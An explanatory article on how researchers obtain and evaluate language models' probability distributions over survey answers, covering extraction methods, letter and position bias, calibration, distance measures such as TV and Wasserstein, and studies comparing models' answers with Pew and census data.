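# Asking language models for probability distributions over survey answers

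## What a distribution from a language model can mean

When a group answers a survey question with fixed options, the shares choosing each option form the group's response distribution. On a question about trust in vaccines, for example, 40% may choose "a lot", 35% "somewhat", 15% "not much" and 10% "not at all". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce percentages of the same form. Researchers use these percentages to test questionnaires before a real survey, simulate societies, and find out whose opinions a model's answers resemble. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the term "distributional alignment" for how closely a model's distribution matches that of a named group.

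A figure of 40% for "a lot" could be an estimate of public opinion, the rate at which the model itself picks that option, or the model's confidence that the option is correct. The meaning depends partly on how the researcher words the request and extracts the numbers.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into next-token probabilities, which sum to one. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

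The temperature setting controls how randomly the model picks tokens. The software divides each score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(score / temperature). If option A's score is 2 higher than option B's, the model always picks A over B at temperature 0, about 98% of the time at 0.5, about 88% at 1, and about 73% at 2.

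Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model's probabilities approximate how often one word follows others in writing, which is a skewed record of the world. For example, language models lean towards describing bananas as green (Wagner and Abend, *Express Your Doubts*, 2025), presumably because people who write about yellow bananas leave out the colour.

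Further training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use. Developers show it examples of helpful replies and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people would prefer. Wagner and Abend stress that the reward is for single replies, never for a distribution over replies. A model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the best reply, although developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. After such training, the next-token probabilities depend more on what makes a good answer than on how often people say something.

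Chains of thought and persona prompting also come up throughout this literature. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, and many recent models, known as reasoning models, produce one by default. Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a described person or as a member of a described group. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gave base models an interview transcript in which the participant has just said "I am a Democrat", followed by the survey question and a blank to fill. It told instruction-tuned models directly to answer as a person with that attribute. Other studies describe individuals in more detail. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) put each question to 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party taken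 from survey data, and pooled the answers. This practice is called silicon sampling.

### Four ways of getting a distribution

The standard method in early work was to read the next-token probabilities directly. The researcher labels the options A to D, ends the prompt where the model should answer with a letter, and records the probability of each letter. Suppose the model gives A 0.54, B 0.27, C 0.06 and D 0.03, with the remaining 0.10 spread over tokens that are not options. Dividing each option's probability by their total, 0.90, gives 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%. This is the token-probability distribution, which papers often call log-probabilities or "logprobs".

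Reading the probabilities of the answer tokens takes a single pass through the model, but models give certain letters or list positions higher probability whatever the options say. Grief-Albert and colleagues preferred to collect free-text answers for this reason. Each option longer than one token also needs a chain of calculations: *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives a figure of 300 to 900 passes for one distribution over 300 airport codes. Many companies reveal the probabilities of only the top few tokens, or of none. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message that says log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

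In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts how often it gives each answer. This requires no access to the model's internals. If the model answers with a single letter at temperature 1, without reasoning first, the proportions converge on the token probabilities. If it does reason first, its answer depends on that reasoning. Repeated sampling then averages over many chains of thought, while a single reading of the token probabilities reflects only one.

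The number of draws varies widely between studies. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) uses five draws at temperature 0.7, so every share is a multiple of 20%. It also tries a variant with five paraphrases of the question instead of five repeats. Grief-Albert and colleagues collected 100 free-text answers per question and had a second model sort them into the survey's options. Even with 100 draws, the estimate of a true share of 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Researchers may also be unable to control the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, the setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

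In the sequence method, the model writes a series of simulated answers in one reply, typically 30 letters (ABBBAAB...), and the researcher counts them. This is a convenient and inexpensive way to simulate respondents. However, the letters are not independent draws, because the model conditions each one on all the earlier ones, and 30 draws give only a rough estimate of the underlying shares.

The last method is to ask the model for percentages. Grief-Albert and colleagues told their instruction-tuned models to estimate a target group's answers and return one whole-number percentage per option, summing to 100. The reply is a stated distribution, which papers call a verbalized distribution. Researchers may average several such replies and rescale any that do not sum to 100.

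A model produces the numbers in a stated distribution, such as "40", token by token, like any other text. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) emphasise in *Speak vs. Know* that these numbers need not match the next-token probabilities that determine which option the model would choose. In most comparisons, the stated distribution is closer to human data than the next-token probabilities are, although *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the reverse for models built to predict human behaviour.

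### Three things the percentages may describe

Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 70% of the time to show how much the possible readings differ. A base model completing a sentence about the toss will reflect how people write about coins, and models have a strong tendency towards "heads" for reasons unrelated to this coin. A model that has to guess the next toss should always answer "heads", because that is right 70% of the time, while guessing heads 70% of the time and tails 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time. A model that has to report the probability of heads should write 70%. All three outputs can be appropriate, and they imply three different distributions.

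The percentages a language model gives for the answers to a survey question can mean different things. They may describe how a population answers, or how the model itself would answer if asked many times, with or without a persona. If the question has a correct answer, they may describe how confident the model is in each option.

The extraction method does not determine which of these meanings a distribution has. Token probabilities without a persona describe the model's own choice, but many studies add a persona and interpret the probabilities as an estimate of a group's answers. This interpretation can be wrong. A model asked to answer as a Democrat may return the option most common among Democrats on every call. That option is the best guess about one unknown Democrat, but returning it every time badly misrepresents how answers vary among Democrats.

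Recent papers have begun to name the distinction. Grief-Albert and colleagues use "emulation" for having a model produce individual answers that the researcher adds up, and "estimation" for having it predict the group's distribution directly. Liu and colleagues distinguish a behaviour distribution, which they read from token probabilities, from a knowledge distribution, which the model states. An estimate can be enough for someone who only wants to forecast a poll, but simulating a thousand people who talk to one another requires individual answers that vary as real ones do.

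The share of people who choose an answer can also differ from the probability that the answer is correct. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey in which roughly 80% of American adults held that the Earth is round and 10% that it is flat, with another 10% unsure. The 10% for "flat" accurately describes Americans but would be absurd as a degree of belief about the planet, and a model that sampled its replies from these shares would tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend accuse several studies of confusing the two quantities, including the benchmark by Meister and colleagues. That criticism seems too strong for the benchmark, because when the request is for the opinions of a named group, the survey share is itself the fact to estimate, and a stated 10% is the right reply. The objection still applies to questions with a true answer, and wherever users will take a sampled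 reply as advice.

### Two senses of calibration

The idea of asking a model for percentages came from research on confidence in factual answers. In that research, a model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, introduced verbalized probability, in which a model states its own confidence. They did so because token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording, and a claim with many possible phrasings may have a low probability in each of them, however certain the claim is. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, extra training on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem.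 The skill carried over to new problems, with mixed results. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the mean squared error of the stated confidence was 22.0 (in percentage terms), against 37.4 for token probabilities. On multiplication and division, token probabilities did better, at 10.4 against 15.5.

A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that instruction-tuned models could do this without extra training. They sorted answers into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, a measure known as expected calibration error. On a set of science exam questions, ChatGPT's error was 0.256 when confidence came from ten repeated samples, 0.234 when the model stated one guess with a probability, and 0.065 when it listed four guesses with a probability for each. This last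 format already has the form of a stated distribution, and Meister and colleagues cite the work as a reason to try the format on opinion surveys.

The match between models' stated confidence and their accuracy on factual questions has remained uneven since then. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen mostly newer models using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and guessing at random among four options while stating 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the fifteen models scored worse than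 random guessing.

None of this establishes that a model can estimate public opinion, where calibration has to mean agreement with the survey shares. A model that matches those shares exactly can still score badly on the usual measure, which compares its confidence with how often its top answer is correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows this using pairs of sentences that 100 people had each sorted into one of three categories, often with considerable disagreement. If a classifier's output were exactly the human shares, its top category would always match the majority's choice and so count as correct, but its confidence would stay well below 100%. Its calibration error came to 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier.

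For the vaccine question, a reply of 40/35/15/10 matches the population exactly. But if we treat the most popular option as the right answer, the reply looks underconfident by 60 percentage points, because it gives that option only 40%. A model could close that gap only by misreporting the public's answers.

A stated distribution can also be an accurate or inaccurate description of the model's own behaviour. If a model gives 40% for "a lot" and then picks "a lot" in 95 of 100 separate calls, the 40% describes its behaviour poorly, even if it is accurate for the public. Liu and colleagues test one part of this by checking whether the option with the highest stated percentage is also the one the model would choose.

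### Measuring the distance to a survey

Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the two distributions directly, question by question, and they use total variation distance (TV) to do it. For a human distribution H and a model distribution M over the same options,

TV = ½ × Σ |H(i) − M(i)|

where the sum runs over all options i. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. It equals the share of respondents who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other.

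TV ignores the order of the options, so that mistaking "a lot" for "somewhat" counts the same as mistaking it for "not at all". The Wasserstein distance corrects for this by counting how far probability has to move along the scale, with one step between neighbouring options. To compute it, add up the shares from the first option onwards in both distributions and sum the gaps between the running totals:

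W = Σ |(H(1) + … + H(i)) − (M(1) + … + M(i))|, for i from 1 to K − 1

where K is the number of options. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), an influential early comparison of models with American surveys, divides the result by K − 1, which makes 1 the largest possible value. Liu and colleagues do the same and subtract the result from 1 to get an alignment score.

Normalised entropy measures the spread of a single distribution p:

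Entropy = −Σ p(i) ln p(i) / ln K

It is 0 when one option has a 100% share and 1 when all options have equal shares. It doesn't measure whether the shares are right.

Suppose now that people answer the vaccine question 40/35/15/10, and that three models give the replies below.

| Distribution | TV | Wasserstein distance | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: 40/35/15/10 | – | – | 0.90 |
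| Close reply: 45/30/15/10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Uniform reply: 25/25/25/25 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Confident reply: 90/10/0/0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

For the uniform reply, the differences are 15, 10, 10 and 15 points, and half their sum is 25 points, or 0.25. The running totals are 40, 75 and 90 for the humans and 25, 50 and 75 for the reply. The gaps of 15, 25 and 15 points add up to 55 points, a Wasserstein distance of 0.55.

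The confident reply correctly identifies the most popular option and the runner-up, and it correctly indicates that most people trust vaccines. The uniform reply contains none of this information and could come from a program that never read the question, yet it scores better on both distances. This is because the human answers are spread out, so a flat guess is never very far from them, while a concentrated guess is penalized for every respondent it leaves out. If people had answered 85/10/3/2, the confident reply would have had a TV of 0.05 and the uniform reply 0.60.

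Real survey questions often resemble the spread-out case. Grief-Albert and colleagues used 59 four-option questions on economic issues from the American pollster Pew Research Center. Giving every option 25% produced an average TV of 0.251 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.547 for the public as a whole, almost exactly the values in the example. When Claude Opus 4.6 stated its distributions, the distances were 0.130 and 0.245. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, the uniform guess had an average TV of 0.363. Putting 100% on each group's most popular answer gave an average TV of 0.712, even though it requires knowing which answer that is.

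Any reported distance should therefore be compared first with the uniform baseline, which is the error of a uniform guess. This baseline varies by group as well as by question. In the Pew data, it rises from 0.251 for the whole public to 0.343 for people who call themselves very liberal, who agree more with one another. The sequence method also has an error floor. In the data of Meister and colleagues, 30 random draws from the true human distribution miss it by an average TV of 0.115, so no model using random draws could be expected to do better.

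Rescaled scores can hide all this. The uniform reply to the vaccine question gets an alignment score of 0.82 out of 1, which sounds respectable. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched the distributions stated by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model prompted without any persona. Mongolia came second, although the model's training text contained almost no Mongolian. Mongolian respondents' answers happen to be nearly uniform, so a flat reply is close to them whether or not the model has learned anything about Mongolia.

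## Census questions and the near-uniform answers of early models

In 2023, researchers began comparing language models' answers to large opinion surveys with people's answers. They used each model's token probabilities as its distribution over answers and looked for the human group whose answers came closest. A test with census questions later that year suggested that many of the same findings could appear even if a model's answers barely depended on the questions.

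### Reading opinions from token probabilities

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues turned 15 Pew polls into OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics from guns to privacy, with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. The team gave each question, with lettered options, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each model and group, they computed an alignment score on every question from the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers, leaving out the option to refuse, and then averaged the scores.

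All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The base models came closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's instruction-tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. All the models were a poor match for widowed people and people aged 65 or over. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group raised its score only modestly.

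These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of how well a model understands public opinion. The smallest model, OpenAI's ada, scored highest. text-davinci-003, a far larger model with extensive further training, had one of the lowest scores because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The one model tested, an instruction-tuned model from Anthropic, gave answers most similar to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the model how someone from China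 or Russia would respond made its answers more similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions did not have this effect, and the model's answers to questions in Russian remained closer to American opinion than to Russian.

Some of the model's answers were far from any country's. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, while 42% of Russians chose that answer. Durmus and colleagues warned that the surveys were not designed for language models, which limits what the results can show.

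### The census experiment

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested the method itself. They used 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey, on subjects such as sex, education, health insurance and income, and compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people in 2019. The latest version of their paper covers 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most are base models, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and GPT-3, and the rest are instruction-tuned models such as Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4.

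Census questions are useful here because the true distributions are well known and differ greatly in shape. The population divides almost evenly on sex, but most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A model that responds to the content of the questions should give nearly equal probabilities to the two sexes and a much higher probability to "no" than to "yes" on the question about births.

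The researchers measured the spread of each distribution with normalised entropy. To compare two distributions, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a model distribution M and a human distribution H,

KL(M ‖ H) = Σ M(i) ln( M(i) / H(i) )

where the sum runs over all options. The KL divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to an option that nobody chose. It also changes if M and H swap places, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the vaccine example, where people answer 40/35/15/10, the close reply has a KL divergence of 0.007, the uniform reply 0.155 and the confident reply 0.604. The similarity score in GlobalOpinionQA is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which also builds on KL. To compute that distance, one takes the KL divergence of each distribution from the average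 of the two, averages the results and takes the square root. This version is symmetric and always finite.

With the options in their original order, the entropy of a base model's answers depended much more on the model than on the question. A given model's answers had about the same entropy for the question about sex as for the question about births. Across models, entropy rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, whatever the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore suspected that the format of the questions was driving the answers.

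### Letter and position bias

To test this, they presented the same questions with the options in different orders, keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They used every possible order where they could, up to 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and up to 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. Over all the orders, each option appears equally often next to the letter A. A model that responds only to content will therefore give A an average probability of 1/k on a question with k options. The researchers defined A-bias as the deviation from this value:

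A-bias = average probability of "A" − 1/k

All the models had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled A. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. The bias was about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

Because A was always the first option, this result could reflect a preference for the letter or for the position. In a further experiment with open base models, the researchers shuffled the letters separately from the positions. Both affected the answers, and the letter generally had the larger effect. The researchers suspected that models favour A because it often begins an English sentence. When they replaced the label B with I, an even more common first word, the small models favoured I instead. Using labels of similar frequency, such as R, S, N and L, somewhat reduced the letter bias but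 strengthened the position bias.

Later studies also found such biases, but their direction and size varied. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for Phi-3-mini, a small instruction-tuned model, and found that average answers shifted towards later options by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten options each and judged the effect of position to be negligible, although up to 15.6% of an option's selections came from prompts that listed it first, compared with the 10% expected if position had no effect. *GYROval* (2026) found that the preferred letter or position differs between models, and that the bias remains even when a model is told that the options are in random order or asked to reason first. It concludes that changing the order is the only workable remedy for models that researchers can access only through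 a company's interface.

### Averaging over the orders

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for these biases by averaging each option's probability over every possible order of the options. Suppose a model gives A 80% and B 20% on every two-option question. When asked whether a person has given birth in the past year, it gives "yes" 80% if "yes" is option A and 20% if "yes" is option B, so the average is 50%. A model that responds only to the letters also ends up with a uniform distribution when there are more options, because each option appears equally often next to each letter.

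The table adds two invented models that also respond to content. Without any letter preference, both would give "yes" 20% and "no" 80%.

| Invented model | "Yes" when it is option A | "Yes" when it is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter preference only (80% on A) | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Same letter preference, plus content | 50% | 6% | 28% |
| Stronger letter preference (99% on A), plus content | 96% | 0.3% | 48% |

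After averaging, the real base models had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question, whatever their size. The differences between small and large models disappeared, so those differences had come mainly from letter and position bias.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the correction. That model would give "yes" a probability of 20% if the letters had no effect on it, but its average is 48%, which looks like ignorance. A near-uniform average is therefore weak evidence about small models with an extreme A-bias. It is better evidence about the largest base models, whose answers were often close to uniform before averaging.

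The entropy of the averaged answers varied much more between questions for instruction-tuned models than for base models, which suggests that the questions' content had some influence. However, the instruction-tuned models' answers were still generally flatter than the census data, and instruction tuning clearly reduced the KL divergence from the census only among the largest models. GPT-4 came closest to the census data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

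GPT-4 may still have been more accurate than a uniform guess on the other 19 questions. If 90% of people answer "no" and a model gives "no" 65%, the model is closer to 50% than to 90% but still much more accurate than a uniform guess. The result shows that GPT-4's answers were too flat, but not how often they beat the uniform baseline.

The researchers also had models fill in whole questionnaires, one answer at a time, with the earlier answers included in the prompt. They collected 500 completed questionnaires from GPT-4 and 100,000 from each of the other models. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these from real census records. It was right more than 90% of the time for every model, whether or not the order of the answer options was randomized. The models therefore did not produce a realistic population this way either.

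### Why a model seems closest to the group with the flattest answers

If a model's answers are uniform, its distance from a group depends only on how uneven the group's answers are. Suppose younger people split 50/50 on a question and older people split 80/20. A model that gives 50/50 on every question matches the younger group exactly and misses the older group by 30 percentage points. Tossing a coin would give the same result, so the match is not evidence that the model represents younger people.

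Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern across US states, with models appearing closer to states whose census answers had higher entropy. They found a similar trend in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. In the Pew polls, people with low incomes have the flattest answers of the income groups, moderates of the ideology groups, and Protestants and Catholics of the religion groups. Santurkar and colleagues had singled out these groups as closest to the base models. People aged 65 or over have the least flat answers of the age groups, and widowed people of the marital groups, and the same study had found both poorly represented by all models. Mongolia's second place in Liu and colleagues' ranking of countries has a similar explanation.

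For most models the trend was already present before the researchers averaged over orders, even though many of those models strongly favoured one letter. The formula for KL divergence helps to explain this. Suppose a model puts all its probability on A and the options come in random order. Its average divergence from a group with shares H(i) is then

(1/k) × Σ ln( 1 / H(i) )

For a uniform distribution, the divergence is the same expression minus the constant ln k, so the two rank all groups in the same order. Both are smallest for the group with the flattest answers. Model answers that have nothing to do with the questions are therefore enough to produce an apparent preference for certain groups.

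Showing that a model represents a group requires evidence that its answers vary from question to question as the group's do. An alignment ranking does not provide this, because a model that gives every option equal probability also produces a ranking of groups, and that ranking is the same whatever data the model was trained on. This could also explain why Durmus and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the amount of reinforcement learning did not strongly affect whose opinions their model's answers resembled.

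Flatness probably does not explain all the findings from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with one random option order per question, which moves a model's preference for a letter onto different options but does not cancel it. Text-davinci-003 then had an alignment score of 0.708 with liberals, 0.687 with moderates and 0.639 with very conservative people. If only flatness mattered, moderates should have come first, as they did for ada, which scored 0.787 with liberals, 0.811 with moderates and 0.809 with very conservative people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift after instruction tuning could be an artefact of letter and position bias, but they did not run OpenAI's models on the Pew polls because of the cost. The random-order scores suggest that the shift was at least partly real.

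### Flat answers and knowledge of opinion

The census experiment is strong evidence against using multiple-choice questions to get survey answers from a model, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stress that this method was their target. The experiment does not show that the models lacked information about public opinion.

A typical question concerned the sex of an unspecified person, and the researchers read off the model's probabilities for the next letter. They also tried eight other prompts on the open models, including some that named the American Community Survey and one that told the model to answer "as if you lived at a household in the United States". The results hardly changed, so the near-uniform answers were not due to one particular wording. But the researchers never asked a model to estimate how Americans as a whole would answer. The letter with the highest probability may also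 not be the answer a model would give in words. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the two often differ in instruction-tuned models.

There is some direct evidence that a model's answers can leave out information it has. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applied probes, small statistical models that make predictions from the numbers inside a neural network. Their predictions were 22–30% closer to real survey distributions than the language model's own answers, but a simple baseline that used other groups' real answers to the same question was closer still. The probes were also almost useless for ranking groups by opinion within a question, with correlations of at most 0.07, when the survey data would have allowed more than 0.8. The probes seem to have recovered something about how people in general answer a question, but very little about how groups differ.

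Asking a model directly for the distribution gives more encouraging results. As the previous section described, Claude Opus 4.6 had about half the error of a uniform guess when it estimated the American public's answers to Pew's economic questions. But that result comes from a 2026 model, so it doesn't establish how much information about public opinion GPT-3 or Pythia contained.

### Evidence from newer models

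No one appears to have directly repeated the census experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, although researchers still use the method it criticised. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) adapts it to reasoning models by reading the probabilities of the first token after the reasoning. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared several models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-mini's alignment score was 95.2% on non-religious questions and about 90% on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores. The researchers conclude that models represent opinion on religion less well. But they don't report an average over option orders or the score of a uniform guess. If the models' answers were close to uniform, the gap could arise simply because people agree more with one another about religion.

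Other studies suggest that many instruction-tuned models now give answers that are too concentrated rather than too uniform. On ten questions about family and health, *SocioBench* (2025) found that Llama-3.3-70B's answers were more concentrated than those of real respondents, while Qwen3-32B's were more uniform. Jang and colleagues tested 100 pairings of a persona with an OpinionQA question, 50 times each, and 57 of the pairings produced the same answer every time.

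When a model's answers are this concentrated, human answers are hardest to match where they are evenly spread. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found that the number of groups GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to match rose with the entropy of human answers, and included nearly all groups on the highest-entropy questions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 25 models, using everyday scenarios instead of opinion questions. Where people split about evenly between two actions, repeated answers from a single model still usually agreed more than 90% of the time. A ranking of groups by how well such a model matches them would tend to favour groups whose members agree with one another, provided the model picks their majority answer.

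## Three ways of asking the same question

The census experiment tested only token probabilities, so it left open whether models would do better if asked another way. Meister and colleagues took up that question in November 2024, giving five models the same survey questions and collecting the answers as token probabilities, as sequences of 30 simulated answers, and as stated distributions. The models, all from 2023 and 2024, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, the then-current versions of Anthropic's Haiku and Opus, and Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct. They published the results at NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference.

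### The questions and the prompts

One hundred of the questions come from OpinionQA, the set of Pew questions introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. Meister and colleagues drew these at random from 500 questions on which American groups often disagree. They compared the models with Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people.

Another hundred questions come from GlobalOpinionQA. The researchers kept 19 countries and chose the questions on which they differed most. For example, 95% of Pakistani respondents called drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, compared with 9% in Britain and 6% in Japan.

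Both datasets deal mainly with politics and cultural values, so the researchers also ran a survey about books. They took 235 titles from a New York Times list of the best books of the past two decades and recruited 346 people online. Each person read summaries of 26 books and rated how likely they were to read each one, on a four-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The groups were Democrats, Republicans, men and women. Republicans were more interested than Democrats in *Redeployment*, a former Marine's stories about the Iraq war, and Democrats were more interested in Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*.

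Each book received only about 18 ratings per group, so the human distributions are rough. The error of 0.115 for 30 random draws, mentioned earlier, would rise to roughly 0.15 for 18 ratings, because such errors shrink with the square root of the number of draws. Even a perfect model could not have an error much below 0.15 on the books.

The researchers used two kinds of prompt to direct a model towards a group. Persona prompts contained a line such as "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats." Few-shot prompts added five similar questions, each with the group's real response distribution. The researchers took the ten questions closest in meaning and kept the five with the most distinct distributions, so that a model could not succeed just by copying. They also ran a version that named no group.

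### Stated distributions came closest

The table gives each model's average TV distance from the human answers. The averages cover all three datasets and both kinds of prompt, but not the version without a group. Anthropic does not reveal token probabilities, so two cells are empty.

| Model | Stated distribution | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
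| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

A uniform guess scores 0.363. All five models beat it with stated distributions and with sequences, but the three models with available token probabilities did worse than a uniform guess when scored on those probabilities. The order of the methods was the same for every model. The difference between Opus and GPT-4 in the first column is within the margin of error.

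Half of the prompts behind these averages contained real survey data from the group in question. With the persona alone, the average TV of the stated distributions ranged from 0.249 (GPT-4) to 0.309 (GPT-3.5-Turbo). This is still better than a uniform guess, but by a smaller margin.

The two text-based methods also require a model to follow instructions about format, and several smaller or older models could not. Llama 2 70B returned a usable stated distribution 97% of the time but a usable sequence only 3% of the time. Llama 3 8B succeeded less than half the time with either method.

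### Why token probabilities lost to a uniform guess

The token probabilities were too concentrated, like the confident reply in the vaccine example. When Pew asked how much belief in God matters for being a moral person, about 55% of respondents chose "important" and 45% "not important". A model that gives "important" a probability of 99% has a TV distance of 0.44 from the survey result, compared with 0.05 for a uniform guess.

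The scores fit this explanation. Putting all the probability on each group's most popular answer gives an average TV of 0.712. GPT-4's token probabilities scored 0.550, about midway between that and a uniform guess. When the prompt named no group, GPT-4 scored 0.714 on OpinionQA, close to the 0.731 that the most-popular-answer guess scores on that dataset.

Putting most of the probability on one answer causes less error where most people agree. On the alcohol question, a model that gave "morally unacceptable" 99% would be almost exactly right about Pakistan, while a uniform guess would have a TV of 0.70. On GlobalOpinionQA as a whole, the token probabilities scored between 0.442 and 0.484, level with or slightly better than the uniform guess at 0.486. The token probabilities therefore did worse than the uniform guess overall because of the American questions and especially the books, where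 a uniform guess scored 0.223 and GPT-4's token probabilities about 0.67.

If a distribution has its options in the right order but is too concentrated, flattening it should help. Meister and colleagues did this with temperature scaling, which replaces each probability p(i) by

p(i)^(1/τ) / Σ p(j)^(1/τ)

where τ is the temperature. A split of 99/1 becomes 71/29 at a temperature of 5 and 56/44 at a temperature of 20. The order of the options never changes, so scaling cannot correct a model that favours the wrong answer.

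Scaling reduced GPT-4's average TV from 0.550 to 0.273 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0.455 to 0.296, close to what each model achieved with the text-based methods. The two models' token probabilities therefore contained useful information about the groups, which had been hidden by how concentrated the probabilities were. However, the researchers chose the temperature separately for each dataset and kind of prompt, by minimising the distance to the human answers. Someone without those answers would have to guess the temperature, and should expect worse scores.

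Llama 3 70B improved only from 0.495 to 0.469, which is hard to interpret. A very high temperature makes any distribution nearly uniform, provided that no option has a probability of exactly zero. Scores at the best temperature should therefore never be much worse than those of a uniform guess, or any worse than those without scaling. Yet Llama's score on GlobalOpinionQA worsened from 0.455 to 0.491. Either the search missed the best temperature, or some options had a recorded probability of zero. Llama's small improvement is therefore only weak evidence that its token probabilities contained less information than GPT-4's.

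### The gap between describing and simulating

Meister and colleagues use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between how well a model describes a group's answers and how well it produces a sample of them. They define it as

Gap = (TV of the sequences / TV of the stated distributions) − 1

The gap was 44% for Opus (0.325 / 0.226 − 1), 35% for Llama 3 70B, 21% for both Haiku and GPT-4, and 9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. It was largest for the model with the best descriptions and smallest for the model with the worst, so a small gap doesn't indicate good descriptions.

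Part of the gap comes from counting only 30 letters. Thirty answers drawn at random from a model's own stated distribution would, by chance, be a little further from the human answers than the stated distribution was. If this sampling error is independent of the stated distribution's own error, a rough calculation puts the effect at about 8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10–12% for the other models. Sampling error could therefore explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's whole gap, but Opus's gap is far too large for that.

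The size of the gap also depends on the questions. On GlobalOpinionQA, GPT-4 had the largest gap, at 29%, and Opus's was 25%. On the questions about books, GPT-3.5-Turbo with a persona did slightly better with sequences (a TV of 0.226) than with stated distributions (0.239). Opus's sequences for the same task had a TV of 0.483, more than twice that of a uniform guess. The ranking of models by gap may not carry over to other surveys.

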